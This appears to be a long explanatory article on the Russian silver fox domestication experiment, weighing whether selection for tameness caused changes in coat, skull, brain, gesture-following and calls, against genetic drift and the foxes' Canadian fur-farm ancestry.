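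Lord and colleagues later looked at the Novosibirsk group's own 1991 statistical analysis and concluded that skull shape did not distinguish the tame line. The literature describes short snouts and misaligned jaws but doesn't give figures for how many foxes had them.

Kistner, Zink and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, measured the skulls again. Geometric morphometrics compares the positions of matching points on each skull, so it can detect differences in overall shape that a few length and width measurements would miss. Unlike the earlier studies, this one included wild foxes from the population that the farm stock descends from, as well as tame and unselected farm foxes. The tame and unselected skulls differed very little in shape and size. Both differed more from the wild skulls, which had a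 less sharply bent base and a larger braincase. Whatever altered the farm foxes' skulls had therefore affected both lines, not just the one selected for tameness. Possible causes include diet, cages and the fur farmers' choice of breeding stock.

The newest skeletal result concerns the limbs and is so far only a conference poster, described in the American Association for Anatomy's press release *A Story Written Below the Skull* (2026). Frederick Foster of Ohio State University and his co-authors, Trut among them, scanned the spongy bone inside the upper ends of the humerus and femur in 30 foxes, with five males and five females from each of three groups that the release calls tame, aggressive and wild. They measured how densely the bone fills its space, how thick its struts are and how consistently the struts line up in one direction. Averages over a whole bone end did not distinguish the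 groups. When the researchers looked at smaller regions, they found that wild foxes had denser bone in the head of the femur, and better aligned struts in its neck, than tame foxes.

The release presents this as a sign that domestication affects the weight-bearing skeleton. Each group had ten foxes, and there were three pairs of groups to compare on three measurements in several regions, so one or two differences could easily turn up by chance. The release does not specify whether "wild" means free-living foxes or unselected farm foxes. If they were free-living, exercise could account for the result, because spongy bone adapts to the loads an animal puts on it, and a caged fox has little room to run. Foster's team plans to study hormones and movement next. Comparing tame and unselected foxes kept in the same kind of cage would help separate the effects of the two.

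## Did selection for tameness cause those changes?

In 2015 Raymond Coppinger, a biologist who studied how dogs evolved, visited a fox museum on Prince Edward Island, Canada, and saw old photographs of spotted farm foxes that looked just like Belyaev's. Kathryn Lord, whom he had mentored, recalls this in The New York Times' *Why Are These Foxes Tame?* (2019). She and Coppinger researched the history of fox farming with Greger Larson and Elinor Karlsson, who both study canine genetics, and their paper came out online in late 2019. Lord and colleagues accept that Belyaev bred tamer foxes and that the tameness is heritable, but they dispute that the experiment links tameness to spotted coats, floppy ears and the other traits on Darwin's list.

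### Fox farming on Prince Edward Island

In the mid-19th century, fur traders wanted to breed foxes instead of trapping them, but most captive foxes would not mate, and the females often ate their young. Charles Dalton and Robert Oulton overcame these problems by giving their foxes large enclosures with hollow logs for dens. According to Lord and colleagues, they had a breeding pair by 1883 and a farm with two pairs by 1887. *Missing history of a modern domesticate* (Rando, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) dates the first record of captive-bred foxes to 1896. By either date, people had been breeding these foxes for more than 60 years when Belyaev began.

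The island breeders selected their foxes for looks. Dalton wanted jet-black fur, Oulton liked white bars on the long outer hairs, and breeders also selected for white spotting and other unusual patterns. By 1913 a breeding pair sold for 30,000 Canadian dollars, roughly half a million US dollars today. The breeders noticed that two white-marked parents occasionally produced pups that held their heads tilted. Belyaev later described the same defect in his own foxes, which suggests that the spots had the same genetic cause in both places. Some island foxes also had floppy ears as adults.

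In 1928 Leo Frank, a promoter of the fur industry, supplied 65 pairs of foxes from an island farm to start fox farming in Russia. Mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mothers to their young, fits this history. In 24 foxes from the experiment, every type was Canadian, and most were from the east. Rando and colleagues, who include Trut and Kukekova, found 15 types in 369 foxes from ten farm populations. All were native to North America, with a few typical of Alaska and the west. Both sides of the dispute therefore now accept the Canadian origin, at least in the maternal line. Mitochondrial DNA cannot rule out that some Eurasian males joined the stock later.

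The new finding in 2019 was that several of the famous traits were present on the fox farms before Belyaev arrived. It was already known that his foxes came from farms. Belyaev had said so himself, although he confusingly called the unselected foxes "wild controls", and *The taming of the neural crest* had pointed it out in 2016.

### How tame were the founders?

Photographs from 1922 show Frank feeding his foxes and holding one in his arms. A fur-trade magazine reported in 1921 that he had brought a tame pair to Montreal, walked them on leashes and taken them to a dance, where girls danced with the foxes around their necks. Lord and colleagues conclude that the Russian stock descended from unusually friendly foxes, and add that Belyaev then chose exceptionally calm ones.

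Kukekova told The New York Times that old photographs are not scientific evidence, and that nothing shows the Canadian foxes actively seeking people out as Belyaev's did. Her objection is reasonable, because Frank was promoting an industry and had good reason to pose with his friendliest animals, and a hand-reared fox looks the same in a picture as one that inherited its calmness. Lord and colleagues found no report that the islanders selected for friendliness, but they did find contemporary experts who linked docility to better breeding. Calmer foxes may therefore have had more offspring even if nobody intended it.

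*Human Social Evolution* reports that by the 1950s most of the farm foxes were aggressive, fearful or both, and only a few were calmer. This fits Trut's first tests. Even the lowest tameness class that Trut later recorded in the tame line was tamer than any ordinary farm fox, so selection had made the line tamer than any of the foxes it started from.

Lord and colleagues argue that Belyaev selected on standing genetic variation, meaning variants that the population already had, which is consistent with there being a few calm foxes among many frightened ones. They use this existing variation to explain why the behaviour changed so fast. Dog breeders who started with nervous dogs saw a change within three generations. Belyaev's rats, whose ancestors lived close to people, changed within 13. His wild otters mostly failed to breed, and he gave up on them. But every response to selection needs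 heritable variation, and selection for tameness could have changed other traits too, whether the variants for tameness were old or new. The foxes' Canadian history is much more directly relevant to their coats and ears than to their behaviour.

### Three tests for a side effect

Lord and colleagues count a trait as part of the domestication syndrome only if it becomes more common as a direct consequence of selection on tameness, through linkage or pleiotropy. They set three tests:

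- **Onset.** The trait must appear, or at least quickly become more common, when selection for tameness begins.
- **Frequency.** It must be significantly more common in the selected population.
- **Association.** Within that population, the tamer an animal is, the more likely it should be to have the trait.

| Trait in the foxes | Where it was first described | More common in the tame line? | Associated with tameness in individuals? |
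|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | Prince Edward Island | Yes, about 12 times | No data |
| Brown mottling | Prince Edward Island | Yes, but rare in both | No data |
| Ears slow to rise | Prince Edward Island | Barely | No data |
| Curled tail | Unknown | Yes, about 9 times | No data |
| Longer breeding season | Prince Edward Island | Yes | No data |
| Earlier sexual maturity | Novosibirsk | Yes, by a month | No data |
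| Altered skull shape | Unknown | Not enough to tell the lines apart | No data |

No trait passes all three, and Lord and colleagues could not find a species in which one does. "No data" means that they found no published comparison, so the traits in the last column are untested rather than failed. Even "untested" is slightly too strong for the breeding season, because their own text cites the early Novosibirsk finding that less fearful foxes bred earlier in the year. That finding links fear to breeding in individual animals, though it is not quite the association they asked for.

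The first reply disputed what the foxes' Canadian history shows about onset. In *Straw Foxes*, the anthropologist Zeder (2020) argued that evidence of a domestication syndrome in the founders cannot logically refute the syndrome's existence, according to the summary in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*. If the Canadian foxes were both friendlier and more often spotted than wild foxes, they had the combination Belyaev would have predicted. The onset test, as Lord and colleagues word it, also doesn't require a trait to be new. A rapid rise in frequency is enough, and white patches did become more common in the tame line.

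Still, the island farms are poor evidence for the syndrome, because their owners deliberately bred for white markings. The remaining question is why some existing traits became more common in the tame line, and answering it requires a comparison with unselected foxes of the same Canadian descent.

### The argument over definitions

Trut and colleagues published a letter alongside Zeder's, and Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered both in *Reply to Zeder and Trut et al* (2020), calling the syndrome an attractive hypothesis that needs evidence. Wright and colleagues raised a different objection in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020). They accept some of the points about the foxes but find the criteria too restrictive for excluding features that nearly all domesticated animals share. They would define the syndrome by the animals' appearance and behaviour, whatever the cause. On that definition,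 they see good evidence for a small core of changes in behaviour, body size, brain size and colour.

Lord, Larson and Karlsson replied in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that the looser definition doesn't help, because so many comparisons use the wrong wild animal. Researchers had compared the brains of domestic horses with those of Przewalski's horses, which turn out to descend from the first domestic herds, and the brains of alpacas with those of guanacos, though alpacas descend from vicuñas. The wild sheep in one comparison belonged to a lineage that split from the closest wild relative of domestic sheep more than a million years ago. Pigs are a better case, but people domesticated them from two distinct subspecies, and domestic pigs and wild boar have interbred ever since.

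Lord and colleagues also ask how much two populations would differ after the same time apart if neither had been domesticated. Almost nobody has worked this out, so a difference between a farm animal and its wild relative could just be the result of separation.

The two sides disagree less about whether selecting for tameness changes other traits than the tone of their letters suggests. Wright and colleagues agree that there is little evidence for pleiotropy. Their core of shared traits could be real and have several causes, which may or may not include selection for tameness, so being right about the definition would not show that Belyaev's explanation of the foxes is correct.

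### Two rival explanations that Trut considered

Trut had tried to rule out other causes twenty years earlier. Her arguments against inbreeding don't rule out genetic drift, and neither does the better one, that some of the new traits are dominant. A dominant variant can become common by chance in any population with few parents, even if relatives never mate.

She also considered whether strong selection for any trait might have caused the same changes. Many genes of small effect influence a trait such as tameness or milk yield, and they interact with the animal's other genes. Strong selection may disrupt those interactions and produce odd, mostly harmful traits. On this account, selecting for longer legs could have produced spotted foxes just as well.

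Trut replied that the oddities would then depend on which mutations the founders carried by chance. Had Belyaev started with 130 foxes from North America, for example, she wrote, he would have ended up with a completely different set of oddities. Wolves, pigs and cattle should differ even more, yet domesticated animals resemble one another, so something common to domestication must cause the resemblance.

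North America was a poor example, because the foxes came from there. The spots, mottling and floppy ears seen in Novosibirsk had all appeared earlier on Prince Edward Island, as one would expect if the outcome depended on the founders' mutations. Her reply also relies on the similarity between domesticated species, which is the point in dispute. The line that the team bred for aggression would give a better test. If strong selection in general disrupts development, spots and curled tails should have become more common in that line too, whereas Belyaev's hypothesis gives no reason to expect it. But the frequencies that Lord and colleagues compiled cover only tame and unselected foxes, so they can't be used for this test.

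### Many foxes, but only one tame line

The team tested tens of thousands of foxes but had only one tame line, which limits what the experiment can show about cause. Measuring more foxes gives a more precise estimate of how much the tame line differs from unselected foxes. But to tell a correlated response from drift, a researcher has to know how much two lines would differ if breeders selected both in the same way, and measuring more foxes from one line gives no information about that.

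Suppose that breeders keep two tame lines and two unselected ones, and that only chance affects how common white patches are in each. There are 24 ways to rank the four lines by how common the patches are, and the tame lines take the top two places in four of them, a chance of one in six. With four lines of each kind, the chance falls to one in 70. Breeders can keep replicate lines of mice, rats and chickens, but this is harder with foxes, which are large and breed only once a year.

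Lord and colleagues stress that the stock passed through at least three bottlenecks: the founding of the island farms, the export to Russia, and Belyaev's choice of animals. The first two came before the tame line existed, so they help explain why farm foxes carry unusual variants, but they can't explain why tame foxes have more of them than other farm foxes do. If chance caused that difference, it did so during the last bottleneck or in the generations after it.

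### Could chance have spread the white patches?

A rough calculation shows how much drift could have done. Drift depends on the effective population size, $N_e$, which is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variation at the same rate as the real one. When few males mate with many females, it is smaller than the head count, because half of all genes have to come through those few males:

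$$N_e = \frac{4 N_m N_f}{N_m + N_f} = \frac{4 \times 30 \times 100}{130} \approx 92$$

Suppose that a single dominant variant causes the patches. If 1 per cent of unselected foxes show them, the variant makes up about 0.5 per cent of the copies of that gene. If 12 per cent of tame foxes show them, it makes up about 6.2 per cent there. The rise to explain is therefore nearly 6 percentage points. With a starting frequency $p$ and $t$ generations, drift alone gives a standard deviation of

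$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{2N_e}\right)^{t}\right]}$$

For $p = 0.005$ and $t = 35$ this is 2.9 percentage points, so the rise is about two standard deviations.

The distribution is extremely lopsided, so the calculation can't stop there as it could with a bell curve. The 130 founders had 260 copies of the gene between them, so a variant at 0.5 per cent would have started with barely more than one copy. In about 95 of 100 such herds, it would have died out by generation 35. Drift doesn't change the variant's average frequency across all herds, so in the few that still had it, its frequency would average around 10 per cent. The chance of drift bringing it to 6.2 per cent or more is about one in 40.

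The calculation assumes that the herd had the same number of parents in every generation, that those parents left offspring at random, that nobody imported foxes, that every fox with the variant shows patches, and that the variant was as common in the founders as in the unselected foxes. None of these assumptions is quite true, so the table shows the results of changing them one at a time.

| Assumption | Standard deviation | Chance of reaching 6.2% |
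|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.9 points | about 1 in 40 |
| 700 breeding foxes throughout, in the same sex ratio | 1.3 points | about 1 in 80 |
| 5% of genes in each generation come from commercial farms | 1.6 points | about 1 in 50 |
| Four founders carried a copy | 5.1 points | about 1 in 12 |

The second row uses the herd's size in 1996, 700 foxes, so it favours Trut's position. Outcrossing reduces drift because each imported fox pulls the line back towards the frequency on commercial farms. Kistner and colleagues write that the team outcrossed to prevent drift and founder effects, but imports at this rate only weaken them. The imports nearly halve the standard deviation but hardly change the chance of a large rise, because they also keep reintroducing a variant that would otherwise have died out. Some other departures make drift stronger. Tame foxes tend to be related, so a breeder who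 picks the tamest often picks relatives, and a popular sire fathers more of the next generation than an average one.

So chance is an unlikely but not far-fetched explanation for the spread of a variant named in advance. It becomes more likely the more traits would have counted as a success. If the founders carried 20 rare, visible variants, each with a one in 40 chance of spreading this far, the chance that at least one would do so is about 40 per cent, and the variants that vanished would probably go unreported. Piebald coats were on Belyaev's list from the start, which helps his case, but the list is long. The ten published versions that Lord and colleagues compared contain some 40 traits, including both smaller and larger bodies.

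### A slight preference would also do

Belyaev set out to see whether selecting for tameness would also produce Darwin's traits, and anyone who scored a fox for tameness could see its coat and ears. Lord and colleagues suspect that this may have unintentionally biased the scores and the choice of which foxes to breed.

A small bias would be enough. For the variant to rise from 0.5 to 6.2 per cent in 35 generations, foxes that carry it would have to become parents about 8 per cent more often than the rest. If breeders kept 20 per cent of ordinary vixens, they would have to keep 21.6 per cent of spotted ones, a difference nobody would notice. The team also bred spotted foxes deliberately to work out how Star is inherited. If pups from those matings went back into the tame line, that alone could have raised the variant's frequency.

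The same arithmetic applies to Belyaev's explanation. If the variant itself makes a fox tamer, an effect of less than 0.05 standard deviations would be enough under the selection intensity of 1.73 in the earlier worked example. Detecting so small a difference between spotted and unspotted foxes in the tame line would take about 18,000 animals. Outcrossing changes these figures somewhat, because imported foxes dilute the variant and selection has to make up for it. But even if Belyaev was right, the association test is very hard to pass for a trait like this, so a study of a few hundred foxes that found no link would be very weak evidence against him. A strong link between spots and temper would be easier to find. Geneticists looked for one in rats selected for tameness and found that white spotting and low fear were not associated in the descendants of a cross. The mapping studies in foxes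 have not tested for one.

### Which changes can tameness explain?

The fall in stress hormones is the change most safely attributed to selection for tameness. It is also the least surprising, because breeders who keep only the foxes that stay calm near people are more or less selecting on the stress response itself. Chance may still have determined how the foxes became calm. They seem to release less ACTH, but a second line might have become just as calm through some other change. The later onset of fear is just as close to what the breeders scored.

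Earlier sexual maturity is the only trait in the table that was first described in Novosibirsk. Lower stress could plausibly cause it, though the original report gives no test of significance. The evidence for a longer breeding season is less clear. Trut wrote that, to her knowledge, nobody had seen foxes mate out of season under natural daylight before. Lord and colleagues found a Canadian farm where breeding ran from 12 March to 4 June in 1913, and a 1922 report of a vixen that bred twice in one season after losing her first litter. If the 1913 dates are those of births, the matings fell between January and April and were not so unusual. Modern farmers house the sexes apart and decide when breeding starts, which makes a natural season hard to observe.

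White patches are the visible trait most likely to be a side effect of selection for tameness. They probably became more common in the tame line, and the 1981 finding that tame mothers have more spotted pups is some evidence of a connection with temperament. But drift, a slight preference for spotted foxes and a small effect of the gene on behaviour would each produce the same 12 per cent, and the published figures aren't enough to distinguish between them.

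Brown mottling is much weaker evidence. Trut calls it semirecessive. If it is close to fully recessive, the underlying variant rose from about 3 per cent to about 6.7 per cent. Under the first set of assumptions, drift from that starting frequency has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, so chance alone could explain the rise. The curled tails may partly be friendly behaviour that observers counted as anatomy, and nobody has published how they are inherited, so the same calculation isn't possible. The ears and skulls of tame foxes hardly differ from those of unselected foxes, so there is little to explain.

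## Did the animals' minds change as well as their temper?

Tame foxes behave differently toward people than other foxes do, but that alone doesn't show that they think differently. Writers on domestication often confuse the claims that tame animals are less intelligent, that they depend more on humans, and that they have the same abilities but use them differently. For example, a dog that gives up on a latch and looks at its owner may be unable to work the latch, may have come to rely on help, or may be able to work it but know that getting its owner to open the door is quicker.

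### Following a pointing hand

Dogs can find hidden food by following a person's pointing hand, turned head, gaze or nod. In *What did domestication do to dogs?*, Udell, Dorey and Wynne (2010) liken dogs' response to a human child's, and write that chimpanzees are much less sensitive to such signals. In *The Domestication of Social Cognition in Dogs*, Hare, Brown and colleagues (2002) found the skill in puppies only a few weeks old, even those that had met few people, but not in wolves raised by people. They took this as a sign that domestication had selected dogs for social skills.

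The Novosibirsk foxes made it possible to test that idea, because their breeders had selected for tameness for 45 years and had never tested whether a fox understood gestures. If the tame foxes understood gestures well, dogs too might have gained the skill without anyone selecting for it. Brian Hare and colleagues published the test in 2005, and Scientific American's *Did Dogs Gain Their Social Intelligence By Accident?* describes its four experiments.

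The first compared 11 tame kits with 11 dog puppies, all two to four months old. Each animal had three or four play sessions in the test room and was tested only once it would take food from the experimenter's hand and from the two bowls. In the test, one experimenter pretended to bait both bowls but left food in only one, while a second held the animal at an equal distance from each. The first experimenter got the animal's attention, for example by snapping their fingers, then pointed and looked at the bowl with food until the animal chose. An animal that chose the empty bowl saw the food but did not get it. Each animal had 18 of these trials and 18 control trials, in which the experimenter looked at the animal and gave no clue.

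The kits and the puppies did equally well with the clue, and both did better than chance. Without it, the ten tame kits that took the control task could not reliably find the food, so smell does not explain their success. The kits did not improve over the 18 trials, so they probably did not learn the rule during the test.

Another experiment tested 17 tame and 17 unselected kits, three to four months old, with two springy metal toys. The experimenter sat in front of a kit's pen, looked and pointed at one toy, and touched it so that it moved and made a small noise. The experimenter then pushed both toys closer to the kit. In a variant, an object appeared to move the toy. Finally, the researchers repeated the bowl task with tame and unselected kits.

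| Kits compared with | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dog puppies | Find food from a point and a gaze | Both beat chance, equally well |
| Unselected kits | Choose a toy after a person moves one | Only the tame kits chose the person's toy more often than chance |
| Unselected kits | Choose a toy after an object moves one | No significant difference between the groups |
| Unselected kits | Find food from a point and a gaze | Both beat chance, but the tame kits did better |

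Scientific American gives no success rates, and "better than chance" can describe a modest skill. Eleven animals with 18 trials each make 198 choices. If the choices are independent, the standard error under pure guessing is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 198}$, or about 3.6 percentage points, so a group that found the food only 57 per cent of the time would beat chance. Puppies and kits could also differ in skill even if they appeared to do "equally well". If success rates were around 70 per cent and puppies were really 10 percentage points better than kits, a comparison of this size would miss the difference about four times in ten, and more often if some animals in each group were much better than others.

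### A new skill, or less fear?

Hare and colleagues concluded that the foxes' skill was a by-product of selection against fear and aggression. Selection may have given the foxes a new ability, or it may have removed the fear or lack of interest that had kept them from applying an existing ability to people. The researchers favoured the second explanation, which fits the results better because unselected kits also followed the pointing hand more often than chance, so they had the ability but used it less than the selected ones.

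That version is hard to distinguish from a plainer one, in which calm kits simply watch the person more. Suppose that a kit watches the hand on a share $a$ of the trials, chooses correctly with probability $c$ when it has watched, and otherwise guesses. Its success rate is

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} + a\left(c - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If two kits both choose correctly 90 per cent of the time after watching, the one that watches on 80 per cent of trials will score 82 per cent, and the one that watches on 40 per cent will score 66 per cent. Anyone who counts only correct choices could mistake the first for the cleverer animal. To separate $a$ from $c$, researchers would have to film where each kit looks and compare only the trials in which it watched the hand.

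The toy experiments suggest that attraction to people matters a good deal. A kit may choose the toy a person has just touched because it likes things people handle, without understanding the gesture. The unselected kits were more inclined to play with the moved toy when an object, rather than the experimenter, had moved it. They could evidently pick up a cue from a moving toy, but the person may have put them off. The tame kits were no more likely than the others to approach an unfamiliar person or object, but they did so much faster when they did approach.

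The breeders' monthly tameness test selected for something quite close to following gestures, though not for that skill itself. In both the test and the bowl task, a hand leads to food. A kit drawn to an outstretched hand could therefore end up nearer the right bowl without understanding pointing.

Some evidence suggests that fear does not explain everything. Kits too frightened to take food from a hand did not reach the bowl task, so the unselected kits that took part were probably bolder than average. Supporters of the by-product explanation add that these kits had intensive exposure to people as they grew up, although Scientific American describes both groups' contact with their caretakers as limited. The wolves in the 2002 study also failed, even though they had grown up with people.

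But raising a wolf by hand does not make it as calm as a dog. Tancredi and Cardinali (2023), in *Being a Dog*, report that wolves trust only particular caregivers and do not easily transfer that trust to strangers. Wobber (2009) notes that wolves, like many primates, can learn to use human cues with training, but doubts that they become as flexible as dogs. The animals in these comparisons differ so much in upbringing that Clark, Elsherif and Leavens (2019), in *Ontogeny vs. Phylogeny in Primate/Canid Comparisons*, used a meta-analysis to weigh its effect against that of ancestry.

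Hare's interpretation has become more modest. His 2002 paper proposed that dogs' social skills were themselves selected for, but *Human-like social skills in dogs?* (2005) traces their origin to selection on fear and aggression. In Air & Space's *Dogged*, he says the change has nothing to do with "major cognitive abilities" and starts with "emotional restraint". The fox results therefore support a limited side effect, in which calmer animals make more use of an ability that their relatives also have. Even this evidence comes from a single tame line of foxes, so chance could have contributed.

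### How foxes call to people

The foxes' calls are better evidence on whether selection changed an ability or its use, because researchers recorded the same lines with people and with other foxes. In *To Bark or Not To Bark?* (2008), Gogoleva, Volodin and colleagues recorded 25 tame, 25 aggressive and 25 unselected foxes as a person stood at the cage. They sorted 12,964 calls into eight types by their spectrograms, which show how a sound's pitch changes over time. Only the tame foxes cackled and panted at people, and only the aggressive and unselected foxes coughed and snorted. All three groups whined.

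In *Kind granddaughters of angry grandmothers* (2009), Gogoleva, Volodin and colleagues then studied crosses between the lines. They compared 125 females in five groups of 25: tame foxes, aggressive foxes, hybrids of the two, offspring of hybrids and tame foxes, and offspring of hybrids and aggressive foxes. An observer classified 25,527 calls without knowing which group a fox belonged to. As a group, the hybrids used every type of call except the bark. But none of the 125 foxes made both a tame call (a cackle or pant) and a hostile one (a cough or snort). Each fox seems to have had one attitude to the person in front of it and called accordingly.

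Selection for tameness changed how the foxes called to people, but not their vocal repertoire. To record foxes with other foxes, researchers put two from the same line in the end compartments of a three-part cage, gave them 12 hours to get used to it, then opened the passages and recorded them for 15 minutes with nobody there. *Effects of experimental domestication of silver foxes (Vulpes vulpes) on vocal behaviour* (Gogoleva, Volodin and colleagues, 2017) reviews the whole series of studies, which covered 471 foxes and 100,702 calls, and reports that the three lines did not differ in how they called to their own kind. All three use all eight call types. Tame foxes can still cough and snort, but don't do so at people, and the same is true of cackling and panting in unselected foxes.

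In the early recordings, the researcher provoked some foxes more than others, moving a hand towards the cage, opening the door or stroking a silent fox until it called. Later tests corrected this by treating every fox the same way. Differences in provocation are also unlikely to explain why some call types were completely absent from a group, and the pattern held in different samples and generations. It is less clear whether the calls count as a side effect. The breeders selected directly for calling by giving higher marks to foxes that whined at people, but all the lines share the whine. The breeders did not score the cackle or the pant, which probably arose because friendly foxes make friendly sounds.

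### Brain scans of both selected lines

Erin Hecht, now a neuroscientist at Harvard, wrote to Trut after watching a television programme about the foxes that did not mention their brains (Harvard Gazette, *New wrinkle in tale of wolf-to-dog evolution*, 2021). She and her colleagues then compared MRI scans of 30 brains from male foxes of the tame, aggressive and unselected lines. They measured grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies, and published the results in *Neuromorphological Changes following Selection for Tameness and Aggression* (2021).

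Both the tame and the aggressive foxes had more grey matter than the unselected ones, and the tame foxes' brains were no smaller. The enlarged regions overlapped substantially between the two lines and included parts of the prefrontal cortex (which helps control behaviour), the amygdala (which is involved in fear), the hippocampus and the cerebellum.

Hecht's team scanned tame, aggressive and unselected foxes, and found that grey matter had increased in both the tame and the aggressive lines. Friendliness towards people therefore cannot be what increased it, and the experiment doesn't support the idea that selecting for tameness shrinks brains. The team might have credited tameness with enlarging the brain if they hadn't scanned the aggressive foxes, and they would have missed most of the change without the unselected foxes for comparison.

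Hecht's team suggests that any strong selection on behaviour, in either direction, may at first work by increasing grey matter. Another explanation is possible. According to the 2009 paper on calls, the breeders of the aggressive line scored fear as well as aggression and repeatedly excluded fearful animals. Today's aggressive foxes are not afraid of people, and attack them instead of backing away.

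| | Tame | Aggressive | Unselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a stranger approaches | Comes closer, tail wagging | Comes closer and attacks | Moves away |
| Cackles and pants at people | Yes | No | No |
| Coughs and snorts at people | No | Yes | Yes |
| Grey matter | More | More | Less |

The animals' calls vary with friendliness, but the amount of grey matter varies with willingness to come closer. Both lines have low fear, even though they are opposites in aggression, so the extra grey matter could still be a side effect of selecting against fear, which is one part of tameness.

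Two other explanations remain possible. One is that foxes in both selected lines take the farm's standard behaviour test and unselected foxes don't, so the selected foxes have had some experience with people that the comparison group lacks. Experience can alter brain tissue, but the tests are short and probably don't account for much of the difference. The other is genetic drift, because with only one line of each kind, the unselected line would have the least grey matter one time in three by chance alone.

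Hecht's team also looked at how the sizes of different brain regions vary together from fox to fox. In a network linking the prefrontal cortex and the cerebellum, this pattern distinguished the three populations along the scale from tame to aggressive. In another, linking the prefrontal cortex and the hypothalamus, it distinguished both selected lines from the unselected foxes. The first network is therefore the more promising place to look for effects specific to tameness. *Selection for tameness, a key behavioral trait of domestication* (2015) reports that such selection increases the growth of new neurons in the hippocampus of adult foxes, which doesn't suggest a general loss either.

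### Do domesticated animals have smaller brains?

The scans showed that parts of the amygdala were larger in tame foxes, which contradicts the widely held view that domestication shrinks the brain. Seven of the ten definitions of the domestication syndrome that Lord and colleagues compared include brain size. *One Health, Two Species*, a review of ageing in dogs and humans, calls a smaller relative brain size a hallmark of domestication in mammals, especially in regions linked to fear and aggression, and puts the reduction in dogs at more than 24 per cent.

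Both findings could be true, because they come from different comparisons. Studies of other species usually compare domestic animals with wild ones, whereas Hecht compared farm foxes with other farm foxes. Kistner and colleagues measured skulls and found that wild foxes had larger braincases than farm foxes, whether tame or unselected. If fox brains did shrink, they seem to have done so on the fur farms before Belyaev's experiment. Calmer foxes may have bred better there, so tameness could have played a part even then, but 60 years of much stronger selection for tameness did not shrink their brains further.

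Pohle, Zalewski and colleagues (2023), in *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral*, report that farm mink have smaller brains than wild mink and that the reduction disappears in feral mink, the descendants of escaped farm animals. This shows that the change is reversible, but not which part of farm life caused it, because feral mink both have to find their own food and do better if they avoid people.

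Body size causes further trouble. Many studies report the brain's share of body weight, which falls as animals get heavier even if nothing else changes. If brain mass $B$ grows with body mass $M$ as $B = kM^{2/3}$, a common approximation for differences between mammals, then

$$\frac{B}{M} = k M^{-1/3}$$

An animal bred to twice the weight of its ancestors would have a brain 59 per cent larger, but 21 per cent smaller relative to its body. Farmers have bred many animals for meat, so the ratio of brain to body weight on its own can make it look as if they had bred for small brains.

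*Volumes of brain structures in captive wild-type and laboratory rats* compared laboratory rats with wild-type rats that also lived in captivity, which removes some of the difference in living conditions. Wistar rats, a common white laboratory strain, had a smaller brain for their body weight than the wild type, and almost all the structures in their cortex were smaller. In a second laboratory strain, the Brown Norway rat, only a few of these structures were smaller. Some of the largest differences were in areas that process sight and sound or control movement. Generations in a laboratory had evidently affected the two strains differently. The differences in size are also hard to interpret, because a rat with a smaller visual cortex may see less well without being any worse at solving problems.

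Biologists disagree about whether brain regions evolve separately (mosaic evolution) or grow and shrink together (concerted evolution). *Selection for reduced fear in red junglefowl changes brain composition* sets out both hypotheses. If mosaic evolution is common, total brain size is a poor measure of what selection for tameness does. Neuroscience News' *Striking Differences in Brain Morphology Between Wild and Domestic Rabbits* (2018) reports on a study that compared brain structure and found differences that fit a change in how rabbits process fear, which would be much narrower than a loss of intelligence.

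### Dogs and wolves

Dogs have lived with people for at least 15,000 years, so they might show the long-term effects of tameness. When food or a toy is out of reach, a dog will readily look back and forth between it and a person, which often gets the person to fetch it. Wolves, even those raised by people, are warier of new objects than dogs. But once their initial fear passes, they explore more, take more risks and keep working at objects for longer, according to Tancredi and Cardinali. Dogs are less afraid but give up sooner, so low fear alone does not make an animal persistent.

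Whether persistence is the better strategy depends on the puzzle. If a researcher locks a box that the animal has learned to open, more effort is useless, and the dog that looks at the researcher is turning to the only possible source of help. If the box can be opened with a little more work, the wolf that ignores the researcher gets the food. The animal cannot know beforehand which kind of box it has. A dog that has spent years with people who open things has good reason to ask for help first, whereas asking would rarely have helped a wolf in a pack. Researchers therefore cannot tell from either choice how well the animal understands the box.

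Dogs and wolves also differ in how they cooperate with their own kind. Tancredi and Cardinali describe wolf packs as families that hunt, defend their territory and raise pups together. Free-ranging dogs live mainly on human food waste and seldom need to hunt as a group. They move between packs more easily, and mothers raise the pups mostly by themselves. This counts against the idea that tameness makes animals more cooperative in general. Wolves are selective about whom they cooperate with, though, and clashes between packs are often lethal. The most likely reason dogs cooperate less is that they can scavenge alone, whereas a wolf needs its pack to bring down a deer.

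None of these differences can be attributed to tameness, because dogs were also selected for many other traits. Early dogs had to live on what they could find around settlements. People killed dogs that were too aggressive, later bred others for particular jobs, and from Victorian times bred many for their looks. Pet dogs also grow up in homes, unlike wolves in packs. Wolves may have changed too. Arctic wolves that people have never hunted show very little fear of humans, and Tancredi and Cardinali infer that centuries of persecution may have made other wolves more fearful than their ancestors. If so, part of the gap between dogs and wolves comes from selection for fear in wolves.

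The same problem affects studies of their brains. Hecht told Harvard Magazine (*Canine behavioral specializations reflected in brain structures*, 2020) that selection for tameness in the foxes involved the prefrontal cortex and the limbic system, which governs emotional reactions such as fight or flight. Such patterns are harder to see in dogs. *Brain–Behavior Differences in Premodern and Modern Lineages of Domestic Dogs* (Barton, Smaers and colleagues, 2025) points out that most Western breeds come from intense selection for appearance and function over the past 200 years. To separate the stages of domestication, the study compares modern breeds with dogs from older lineages.

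### Less intelligent, more dependent, or differently inclined?

The claim that tame animals are less intelligent has the least support. To establish it, researchers would have to find that tame animals do worse at tasks that don't involve people, when both groups are equally fearful and equally interested. The closest test in the fox studies was the experiment in which an object moved the toy, and the tame kits did not differ significantly from the others. But one simple task is not enough to show that their general problem solving is intact. Wolves do keep handling objects for longer than dogs, but dogs may stop sooner for reasons other than being unable to continue.

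Dogs have plausibly become more dependent on humans, but needing people is different from liking them or turning to them when they are nearby. Free-ranging dogs raise their own pups and find their own food, but most of that food is what people throw away, so they depend on human settlements more than on anyone's help. In the fox experiment, tame foxes seek out people much more than unselected ones do, but the experiment cannot show whether tameness causes dependence because both groups live in cages and get all their food from keepers.

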